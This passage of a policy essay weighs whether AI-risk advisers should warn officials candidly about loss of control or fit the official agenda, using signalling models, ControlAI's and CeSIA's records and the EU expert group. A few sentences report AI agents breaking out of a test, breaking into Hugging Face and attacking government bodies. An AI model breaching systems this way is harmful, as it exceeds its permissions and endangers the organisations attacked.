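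If contrast does help an adviser on AI, it may also make her somewhat less candid. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates could strengthen the effect by dissociating themselves from the radicals. An adviser who thinks a halt would be a mistake can do this honestly, but one who privately agrees with the campaigners would be exploiting the minister's false belief that she does not.

### Inviting somebody else to say it

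A cautious organisation can also invite outspoken researchers to its events. AI Safety Connect, which brought policymakers together with Roman Yampolskiy, meets twice a year, alongside the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. It convenes policymakers, companies and academics, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). At its New Delhi session in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI safety needs international coordination because the harms cross borders.

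Such events also give officials a second source. Segerie says he often ignores a problem until a second, independent person raises it, and he expects that officials do the same.

But the guest's view may be far from the host's. Segerie describes Yampolskiy as arguing for a 99.999% chance of doom. If the host puts the chance at one in twenty, officials will hear a warning she thinks is far too strong and may dismiss the whole subject. She could invite a second speaker whose estimate is closer to hers, or give her own estimate when she introduces the first.

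### Where the arrangement breaks down

Dividing the work fails if every insider leaves out the same risk. Around ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but did not name any, even cyber-attacks, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. Segerie considers this a defensible bet, but if they all make it, officials learn nothing about loss of control from any of them. CeSIA declined to sign and named the risks in its own submission.

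Outsiders can also discredit insiders. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had earlier parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

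Neither episode shows that officials stopped listening to insiders. But opponents can easily link the two sides of the AI safety movement, because many of its leading figures share donors and speak at the same conferences. The movement's experts disagree about how much harm outspokenness does. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some said pushing weird or extreme views had put people off, while others thought the movement had been too insular or had neglected policy.

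The arrangement can fail even when everybody behaves well, because officials may treat an insider's silence as evidence. Suppose a campaigner's warning leaves a minister thinking there is a 50% chance that loss of control is a serious danger. He looks through his trusted adviser's memos and finds nothing about it. He assumes there is an 80% chance she would have mentioned the danger if it were serious and a 10% chance if it weren't. Her silence is therefore four and a half times as likely if the danger isn't serious as if it is, so his estimate falls to 18%.

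In fact the adviser said nothing because she had left the subject to the campaigners, and she would have done so either way, so her silence should not have changed his mind. If he consults two more advisers with the same strategy and counts each silence as separate evidence, his estimate falls to about 1%. He then believes the campaigner is wrong because three advisers he trusts were silent, even though all three may agree with her.

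The adviser can prevent this with one sentence. If she writes that her memos cover only cybersecurity and that he should ask others about loss of control, he has no reason to move from 50%. If she writes that she shares the campaigner's concern, he moves to 89% under the same assumptions, though she may then seem less moderate to him.

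## The conditions under which holding back now pays off later

An adviser who leaves the risk of losing control of AI out of her memos often plans to raise it later, once the minister trusts her. Segerie thinks the minister will take her warning more seriously by then, while Soares and Alfour think it will probably come too late. They disagree partly about quantities that could be estimated, such as how often a blunt adviser gets a second meeting. Economists worked out some of this logic well before anyone applied it to AI.

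### How an honest adviser comes to give false reassurance

In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris imagines a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She isn't racist, and neither is the policymaker she advises. But racists also oppose affirmative action, so if she says what she thinks, he will be more inclined to believe she is racist and will discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is bad, even though she cares only about good policy.

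An adviser on AI has the same difficulty if the minister suspects her of being an alarmist. In Morris's model, applied to this case, the two meet twice, each time to discuss a different danger that has an even chance of being serious. The adviser has evidence that points the right way, say, three times in four, and she either warns or reassures the minister. She may be impartial and want whatever he would want if he had her evidence. Or she may be an alarmist who wants him to act whatever the evidence shows, perhaps because she was certain of the danger before she saw any. After he acts, everyone learns whether the danger was serious, and he revises his opinion of her before they meet again.

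At the last meeting the adviser has no future reputation to protect, so an impartial adviser reports her evidence honestly and an alarmist warns whatever her evidence. A warning therefore persuades the minister more when he is more confident that the adviser is impartial. If he is 90% sure, her warning raises his estimate of the probability that the danger is serious from 50% to 70%, compared with 58% if he is only 50% sure.

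At the first meeting, alarmists still warn more often than impartial advisers do, so any warning counts against the person who gives it. Suppose alarmists always warn, and the minister starts out 50% sure that his adviser is impartial. If she warns him and the danger proves serious, his confidence in her falls to 43%, even though she was right. If the danger isn't serious, it falls to 20%. If she reassures him, he becomes certain that she is impartial, because an alarmist would have warned him. He remains certain even if the danger proves serious.

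An impartial adviser who sees evidence of danger must therefore choose between a better decision now and more trust later. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she will always warn honestly only if the later decision is less than about twelve times as important as the present one. If it is far more important than that, the minister learns nothing from the advice. As impartial advisers give more false reassurance, the minister learns less from being reassured, so each further false reassurance does less harm and becomes more tempting. Alarmists stop warning too, since nobody would believe them. Both kinds of adviser then say the same thing, so the minister ignores them, and the impartial adviser's reputation does not improve even though she hid her evidence to protect it.

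An adviser who thinks a future decision on loss of control matters a hundred times as much as the reporting rule is well past that threshold. Morris points out that information is certain to be lost only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which is also when losing it does the least harm. This may reassure an adviser who tones down her advice on the reporting rule so that the minister will believe her about loss of control, but it shouldn't reassure one who keeps quiet about loss of control when the minister could act on it now.

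The result weakens if the adviser can prove what she saw, or if she values telling the truth for its own sake. She can show a minister the records of AI agents breaking out of a test, but she can't prove her judgment about how systems much more capable than these will behave. In Morris's account, euphemism does no harm if the listener can decode it, as when a minister knows that "unacceptable risks" means loss of control. The minister's suspicion also has the benefit of giving real alarmists a reason to moderate their claims.

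Experiments support parts of this account. For *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) asked students at two Californian universities about sensitive subjects such as illegal immigration, and led some of them to think that other students might see their answers. Those students' answers were 30 to 50% less informative than anonymous ones, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*. Other students tended to take the answers at face value unless the experimenters made the social pressure explicit. In a laboratory study, Chung and Harbaugh found that experts pandered to what decision makers favoured, and that decision makers only partly discounted the advice. Most of their subjects were at least somewhat averse to lying, so the complete breakdown in Morris's model may be rare.

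None of these subjects was advising a minister. A private memo also protects an adviser less than anonymity protected the students, because its reader is the minister whose opinion she worries about.

### Warnings from people who usually reassure

A reputation for moderation might make an adviser's later warning more persuasive. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) uses Randall Calvert's 1985 model of political advice to argue that a leader can learn something from a biased adviser that a neutral one could not tell him. If a general who favours nearly every war advises against one, the president has good reason to think it would go badly.

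Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that loss of control is a serious danger. A campaigner warns him about it, but he thinks she would do so 95% of the time if the danger were serious and 80% of the time if it weren't, so her warning raises his estimate only to 12%. He thinks another adviser, known for playing down such fears, would warn him 30% of the time if the danger were serious and 3% of the time if it weren't. A warning from that adviser alone would raise his estimate from 10% to 53%.

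Calvert showed that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek advice from a source that shares his bias. A minister who is sceptical about AI risk may expect a campaigner to urge regulation whatever the facts, so only a fellow sceptic could change his mind.

This is weaker support for holding back than it seems. The second adviser's warning persuades the minister because he thinks she is hard to alarm. If she was alarmed all along and was waiting for the right moment, her warning gives him no new information about the danger, and he was wrong to move to 53%. He may also trust her less once he finds out. Someone who really is sceptical can give such a warning honestly, as Jack Shanahan did in his qualified endorsement of Soares's book.

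An adviser's own aims also limit how precisely she can credibly report a risk. In the model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an expert who wants a somewhat different decision from her listener can credibly tell him only which broad range the truth falls in. Suppose an adviser wants a minister to be a little more cautious than he wants to be. If he took her exact figure at face value, she would gain by raising it slightly. He knows this, so he can rely on her only for something like "low" or "high". She won't say "high" when the risk is low, because that would make him more cautious than even she wants. The ranges can be narrower when their aims are closer. An adviser therefore has good reason to show a minister where their aims coincide, but pretending that they coincide would not make her figures more reliable.

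### A worked example with two meetings

Suppose an adviser can speak candidly about loss of control at her first meeting with the minister or hold back until a later one. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A value of 1 is the value of getting a strong policy on loss of control, such as a licensing system for the largest AI training runs, so 0.02 is worth as much as a 2% chance of getting that policy.

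| Quantity | Meaning | Value | A higher value favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | What candour at the first meeting is worth | 0.02 | Candour |
| s | Modest gains from holding back, such as a better reporting rule | 0.005 | Holding back |
| q | Chance that she keeps her access after candour | 0.3 | Candour |
| r | Chance that she keeps her access after holding back | 0.9 | Holding back |
| t | Chance that a later opportunity comes in time | 0.8 | Holding back, if r × c exceeds q |
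| c | Chance that she then speaks, having held back before | 0.9 or 0.4 | Holding back |
| b | What speaking at the later opportunity is worth | 0.10 | Holding back, if r × c exceeds q |

An adviser's candour is worth a + q × t × b, where a is what she achieves at once and q × t × b reflects her chance of being heard again. Holding back is worth s + r × t × c × b. The factor c accounts for the possibility that an adviser who has held back once may do so again.

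| Case | Holding back | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| She will probably speak later (c = 0.9) | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| She will probably stay silent (c = 0.4) | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| She will probably speak, but a later chance is unlikely (c = 0.9, t = 0.3) | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Holding back is better if c, the chance that she speaks up later, is above about 0.54. In general, the break-even value of c is q/r + (a − s)/(r × t × b). The first term is one third here, so she would need at least a one-in-three chance of speaking up later even if candour at the first meeting achieved no more than holding back. The second term grows as t falls, and if t is below 0.25, holding back is worse even if she is certain to speak up later.

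She could also take a middle course, writing one sentence that says loss of control worries her most and spending the rest of the memo on the reporting rule. If that halves a to 0.01, still brings the modest gains, and leaves her with a 0.8 chance of keeping her access, it is worth 0.079, more than either of the other options. It is better than holding back with c at 0.9 as long as her chance of keeping access is above about 0.69. Much of the practical dispute therefore depends on how officials react to one honest sentence, which is easier to find out than how they react to bluntness in general.

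### Which position depends on which quantity

The case for advising within the agenda depends mostly on the gap between q and r, which Segerie thinks is wide where only a few officials matter. He also expects a trusted adviser's warning to carry more weight. If b were 0.20 for an adviser who had held back and still 0.10 for a candid one, the break-even c would fall from 0.54 to 0.27. An election that might remove the minister would hurt both kinds of adviser. If it cut q and r in half, holding back would still be the better choice when c is 0.9, but only narrowly, at 0.037 against 0.032.

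The weakest part of this case is c. A commenter on Segerie's essay warned that trusted advisers become reluctant to raise disturbing subjects. If so, c falls as r rises, which is the effectiveness trap. An adviser who plans to hold back should therefore estimate c from her past behavior rather than her intentions, since most people who postpone a difficult conversation sincerely intend to have it.

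Alfour thinks a and q are both high. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, he reports that ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers and won its 112 supporters in little more than a year, although experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive to warnings about extinction. This is good evidence that many lawmakers will listen to a frank briefing and then sign a statement, but it is weaker evidence about a. One critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, looked up five of them, and found just one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. It is also weaker evidence about q in a minister's office, because most lawmakers don't control the continuing access that a ministerial adviser could lose.

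Soares's advice to be frank but courteous is a way to raise q. If courtesy raised q above about 0.62, candour now would be better than holding back, even if an adviser who held back had a 90% chance of speaking later. Soares also thinks there may be little time left, which would make t low.

An adviser who raises human-level AI or loss of control with members of the US Congress probably risks less access than she would have in 2023, because more of them already discuss these subjects. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie counts 40 current members who have done so publicly, up from a handful in early 2023. But he credits only about three of the 40 with a much deeper understanding, so she may still have a lot to explain.

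People who want to divide the work expect someone else to supply most of a. If a campaigner has already told the minister about loss of control, the adviser's candour might add only 0.005. Holding back would then be worth 0.034 and candour 0.029, even with c at 0.4. But if the minister takes the adviser's silence as a sign that the campaigner is wrong, a resulting loss of about 0.005 would cancel that advantage.

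Researchers could estimate several of these quantities. For evidence about q, they could ask officials which advisers they stopped seeing after a frank conversation. For evidence about c, they could compare advisers' early memos with their later ones. a and b would be much harder to measure, because officials rarely know which conversation changed their minds.

### What the calculation leaves out

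The formula counts only results. Alfour thinks honesty matters in itself, and that people at a policy organisation who believe in extinction risk are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. Someone who agrees with him has no reason to act differently on learning that c is 0.9. A less demanding view would let the adviser hold back as long as she doesn't mislead the minister. She could then use the formula to choose among the honest options.

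It also treats q and r as facts about one adviser and one minister, when they depend on who else is involved. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) model a policymaker who learns most from an adviser who shares his leaning, but can persuade parliament more easily with one closer to its median member. A minister who privately agrees with a candid adviser might therefore still drop her if parliament thinks she is an extremist. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find that a leader with two advisers may do best to drop the more like-minded one, because this keeps the other, who is better informed and more biased, truthful.

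The example also assumes that the adviser is right about what the strong measure is worth, but she admits that her estimate of the danger could be off by a factor of five. Suppose the measure is worth a fifth of what she thought, while the reporting rule is worth as much as she thought. Then holding back is worth more, 0.011 to 0.009, even with c at 0.4, because the modest gains make up a larger share of the total. If the measure would do more harm than good, persuading the minister to adopt it would be a mistake at either meeting. Waiting could help her discover this, but only if she uses the time to show her reasoning to people who might disagree.

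## Whether advice that fits the agenda has more influence

It is hard to say whether ControlAI or CeSIA has had more influence, because ControlAI is best known for collecting lawmakers' signatures and CeSIA for changing official texts. Lawmakers can sign a statement without changing any law, and an adviser can get a question into an official document without convincing anyone that AI is dangerous. Neither record is direct evidence of how a minister would respond, because ministers can make policy themselves and most of the people campaigners and researchers have counted cannot.

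### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians about extinction risk in late 2024, with about three staff on the job and no contacts in Parliament. One of its policy advisers, leticiagarcia (2025), writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she got many of her meetings by emailing strangers and following up when they did not reply. Between 80 and 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech.

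She began by telling lawmakers that in 2023 Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She didn't open with her own claim that AI might kill everyone because she expected lawmakers to ask how, and thought a campaigner lacked the standing to convince them on her own word.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which she then asked them to support, opens with the same 2023 warning. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth, science and public services, warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and finally calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

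More than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's text by February 2026, although several MPs and parliamentary staffers who saw it early on had told the group that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, gives the latest detailed count, which is 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who had not backed the campaign before their meeting, about 48% signed.

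ControlAI has had a similar response in Canada. Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* having briefed more than 135 lawmakers there almost alone, and more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support a statement of their own.

The staffers were plainly wrong, and an adviser who avoids the word "extinction" because she thinks no politician will engage with it should reconsider. But the campaign is a poor test of whether candour or fitting the agenda has more influence, because ControlAI did both. It was frank about the size of the risk, and it tied its request to economic growth, national security and a promise the government had already made. In meetings with Labour politicians, leticiagarcia asked them to keep that promise. Signatories also didn't have to say that they expected AI to cause extinction, only that eminent people had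 warned of it, and the statement did not mention the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

In this respect the campaign resembles the middle course open to the minister's adviser, one candid sentence in a memo about the reporting rule.

### How good a result is 125 signatures?

ControlAI didn't ask a comparison group of similar lawmakers to sign a milder text, so we can't tell whether leaving out the mention of extinction would have brought in more signatures or fewer. The lawmakers who accepted a 45-minute briefing were probably more open to ControlAI's message than those who ignored the email, and leticiagarcia at first looked for people with an interest in AI.

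The signatures are not independent of one another either. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that sign-ups became easier after the first 40 or 50. Supporters introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had signed. Some later signatories may have been influenced as much by their colleagues as by the argument.

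The analysis by lgonza sets the campaign beside eight others and concludes that it was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. It openly declares a conflict of interest, since its two writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. It also counts peers and members of the devolved legislatures in ControlAI's total, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. Using the same figures but counting only MPs gives a less flattering picture:

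| Campaign | What it wanted | MPs | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | About 46 | 16 months | 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 3 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 |

ControlAI had a harder job than the other campaigns. Most voters already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began. Friends of the Earth ran the Big Ask with well over 100 staff and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, who only had to sign a parliamentary motion. ControlAI's result is impressive for three people working on an unfamiliar subject, but 46 MPs are about 7% of the House of Commons.

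The Big Ask also got the law it called for, the Climate Change Act of 2008, but it had an enormous public campaign behind it, which ControlAI does not have. Political support can also shrink. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of Conservative MPs, once had more than 130 members but fell to 49 after the 2024 election.

ControlAI could run a better test at little cost by listing the lawmakers it has not yet approached and picking half of them at random. It would invite that half to a briefing on extinction risk and the other half to one on AI and national security, then count how many in each group came, how many signed, and how many later raised the subject in Parliament.

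### From signatures to policy

Some supporters have done more than sign. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI's briefings led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a government cyber-security bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

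In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support it. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

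This matters for Alfour's argument that lawmakers who make an easy commitment will go on to harder ones. Asking a prime minister to ban a technology is much harder than endorsing a general statement, yet the request drew 70 names, not far below the 93 who had signed the statement at Westminster by May. Nobody has published how many people signed both, so some of the 70 may be newcomers, in which case fewer of the original signatories signed the request than the totals suggest.

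The government said the bill was not the right approach. Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced models there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the legal position, since a developer who copies unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit.

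Narayan had clearly heard the argument, and he still rejected the measure. In November another signatory, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, was preparing to lead a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first in the Commons on the subject. ControlAI has changed what some lawmakers are willing to say in public, but it has not yet changed the law, which would be a lot to expect of any group in two years.

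### What CeSIA can claim

CeSIA's results are smaller and in some ways easier to check. Segerie points to its additions to the questionnaire that companies answer under the G7's Hiroshima process, which is administered by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He also credits CeSIA with influencing the section on AI behaviours in a draft on red lines at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Someone with the successive drafts could check whether CeSIA's proposed wording was included.

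It would be harder to tell whether the wording would have gone in without CeSIA's memo. Other organisations may have asked for the same question about whistleblowers, or an official may have wanted it from the start and found the memo convenient to cite. The question also can reduce risk only if companies answer it honestly and somebody acts on bad answers.

Segerie opened his essay on insider work with a list of major achievements in AI governance and wrote that CeSIA had taken part in some of them. A reader who works closely with the French AI safety community objected that influence of this kind is very hard to measure, and that the outcomes Segerie partly credited to CeSIA seemed unlikely to have come from its work. Segerie replied that he meant the list to show that invisible work exists. He then edited the essay to say that CeSIA had not been present for the vast majority of the discussions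 behind those achievements.

Segerie's list of results that outsiders could check included the questionnaire, the UNESCO draft, an opinion poll and a video by Hugo Décrypte, a popular French news presenter. The poll and the video are public work, so some of CeSIA's best evidence of influence comes from the kind of activity that ControlAI recommends, although Segerie uses the poll mainly to reassure officials in private.

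CeSIA's record suggests that officials will accept specific, modest wording from an adviser they know. It can't show that they would have refused the same wording from an adviser who had first warned them about extinction. Segerie has tried both approaches with officials and prefers the modest one, but he was also more experienced and better connected by the time he switched to it.

### What the public responds to

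Experiments could settle some of this, and researchers have run large ones on members of the public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest and persuasion, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act on them. On an index that set environmental damage at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

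More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so they were not just being polite to the researchers. Campaigners who want people to march or write letters should take the result seriously. But the index ranks harms against each other, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act.

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, using experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who saw material about catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

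These results are compatible. A story about extinction can make people more worried without leading them to act, perhaps because they cannot see what they could do. If the minister responds as the participants did, a sentence about loss of control won't make him care less about hospitals and power companies.

The minister may not be like the survey respondents, for the same reasons that the experiments on radical flanks are weak evidence about ministers. Social Change Lab also asked which harm would move an ordinary person to take part in politics, whereas the minister is already in politics and wants to know which of several measures to adopt. And while a respondent can be very concerned about everything, the minister has to divide a fixed amount of time and money, so an afternoon spent on loss of control leaves one less for the reporting rule.

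The trial and ControlAI's campaign suggest that results from one audience may not hold for another. Extinction was the least effective subject with the public in the trial, yet nearly half of the politicians who discussed it with ControlAI signed. The politicians had chosen to attend, they had a long conversation instead of a short text, and ControlAI gave them something easy to do at the end. In leticiagarcia's experience, lawmakers also welcomed the chance to ask basic questions about AI, which a printed text does not offer.

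Public opinion can still affect the minister indirectly. Segerie thinks child safety dominates discussion of AI in several countries mainly because voters care about it, regardless of what experts would prioritize. An adviser who warns of loss of control may persuade the minister, but he may still be unwilling to use his political influence on a danger that his voters rarely mention.

### Experiments on officials

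Very few researchers have experimented on people who hold office. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Legislators engaged about as much with emails that told a story as with emails that offered expert information, and more with either than with emails that did neither. But clicking on a link is a much smaller step than even signing a statement, and the experiment did not test warnings about extinction.

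Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, came closer to measuring a change in policy. They told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

This is encouraging for advisers who favour decision relevance. A mayor could order the letters himself, they cost little, and he had an obvious interest in collecting more tax. But the experiment did not include an expensive or unwelcome recommendation, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the advice fitting what mayors already wanted. The letters also had good evidence behind them, whereas AI risk advisers have no trial in which a licensing system prevented a loss of control.

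### Perhaps most officials have never heard the argument

Both sides may be overrating the importance of framing. One adviser who briefs ministers' staff and senior civil servants in Europe argued in an online discussion that the real problem is that too few conversations take place. Of the policymakers this adviser deals with, perhaps 2% had heard enough about the risk to have an opinion. Another 10% or so had heard something, mostly from people who dismissed it. The remaining 88%, including some in very important positions in AI governance, had never discussed it with anyone.

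These are one person's impressions, but suppose an adviser briefs 12 of 100 officials and persuades a quarter of them, or three. With a framing that worked twice as well, she would persuade six. If she instead kept her old framing and colleagues briefed another 48 officials with the same success, together they would persuade 15.

Records of ministers' meetings in Britain suggest the same. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI, industry had nearly nine meetings for every one with anybody else. ControlAI was mainly approaching backbenchers, so the difference doesn't show that ministers turned it away. But given these numbers, a minister who has never heard a serious case for worrying about loss of control has probably heard a good deal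 about the benefits of AI.

However, framing and exposure are hard to separate, because an adviser's framing affects how many conversations she gets. Segerie argues for being useful largely because useful advisers are invited back. ControlAI's experience suggests that persistence can partly substitute for usefulness in getting meetings, at least with legislators, of whom there are hundreds. The adviser in the online discussion would presumably want more people to be both useful and persistent.

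Reaching officials doesn't guarantee influence either. American officials received the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia and did almost nothing with it. When 88% of officials have not heard an argument, we also can't assume they would respond like those who have. The easiest people to reach are often those already interested. The only policymaker who had ever mentioned Soares and Yudkowsky's book to the European adviser was Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI and whom ControlAI lists among its supporters.

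### Perhaps events matter more than advisers

British ministers knew about the risk of losing control of AI long before they treated it as urgent. The House of Lords Library notes that both the current and previous governments had acknowledged the risk and supported work to reduce it. In early 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology minister, called such a loss of control "catastrophic", but leticiagarcia found that his government was more interested in how AI could help growth and public services.

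After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the government, in a letter that UK Parliament published, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. By early October, AI agents had reportedly carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic added to the alarm. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones responded to warnings from Coxon and a colleague by calling for an international treaty.

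On 30 November, days after the attack on the work and pensions ministry, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair himself. He also promised to seek an international agreement with the central principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber-defences, testing advanced models and protecting public services. The government will also pass its cyber-security bill, which requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

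The sequence fits the view that events influenced Burnham, but the attack on the ministry can't explain everything he said. His main warning was that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement, which a cyberattack on a benefits system gives no reason to expect. He attributed this concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. According to The Straits Times, the institute wrote to him that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The incidents probably made him more willing to listen, and his advisers then told him about a danger that the incidents had not revealed.

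It is harder to say which kind of adviser deserves the credit. The AI Security Institute's letter was candid advice from inside government, which is roughly what Segerie hopes a trusted adviser will give. ControlAI had been telling Parliament about superintelligence for two years, and 70 lawmakers had written to Burnham about it in September. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham only took office in July. He has not accepted its proposed ban.

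The change of prime minister also complicates any comparison with 2025, since a different leader might have reacted differently to the same advice. Comparing Britain with other governments is more useful. They all learned of the same incidents in 2026, but they had heard from very different numbers of advisers beforehand. If events were the main cause of the change in Britain's position, governments that hardly anyone had briefed should have changed theirs about as much.

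## Whether advice that fits the agenda leaves out larger risks

The minister's adviser might change what he does about hospitals and power companies without telling him that loss of control worries her more. Soares and Alfour think advisers leave out the largest risks all the time, and many documents about AI do contain little on them. But authors may also omit a risk because they disagree about whether it is real, or because they have too little evidence to write anything useful. Knowing what the authors believed, or at least what their earlier drafts contained, helps to tell which explanation is right.

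### Europe's expert group on AI

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethical guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. In slides posted by the European Parliament, one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. *No red lines*, for which Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members, puts industry's share at exactly half because it also counts three lobby associations.

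The Commission wanted Europe to invest in AI and use more of it, and the work of its High-Level Expert Group on AI had to serve that plan. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave its aim as "to foster a climate most favourable to AI's beneficial innovation and uptake".

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to list things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked draft called such uses "Red Lines". In the draft it published in December 2018, the group called them "critical concerns" instead and acknowledged that its members had not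 agreed on the extent to which they were concerns. The final guidelines of April 2019 contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

Metzinger and Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, both blamed the industry members. Pachl singled out the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The lobby group's head declined to comment, so the published account comes from people who lost the argument. Even on their account, industry changed how firmly the guidelines dealt with these dangers more than which dangers they covered. The final text still listed covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as concerns.

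The group treated long-term risks differently. Its December draft had a short entry on them. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, says in *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* that the entry covered artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision. Metzinger and others wanted the guidelines to warn that AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently of people. Two fellow academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the warning stayed. The group removed it but left a footnote saying that some members thought superintelligence and artificial consciousness could be long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

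In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger draft passages that were later cut, shared Metzinger's disappointment. Yet the best explanation for this omission is honest disagreement. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) calls the question of whether to include human-level AI the "most blatant example" of irreconcilable opinions. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission and had some reason to make its disagreements look ordinary. But the public consultation drew more than 500 comments that were split in the same way, and most of the commenters had no place in the group to protect. Klöver and Fanta note that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, but they offer no evidence that this influenced him.

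Thin evidence also played a part. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, so the two sides were partly arguing about whether such a catastrophe belongs in a practical guide. A paragraph on superintelligence doesn't help a company check its recruitment software. An editor could have cut it for that reason alone, although in December the group had thought it relevant enough to include.

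Including the footnote was more candid than leaving out the experts' disagreement. But readers can't tell from it whether "many others" meant ten members or forty, or how likely the minority thought the danger was. The dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons were also in footnotes, and officials could easily drop them when releasing information to the public.

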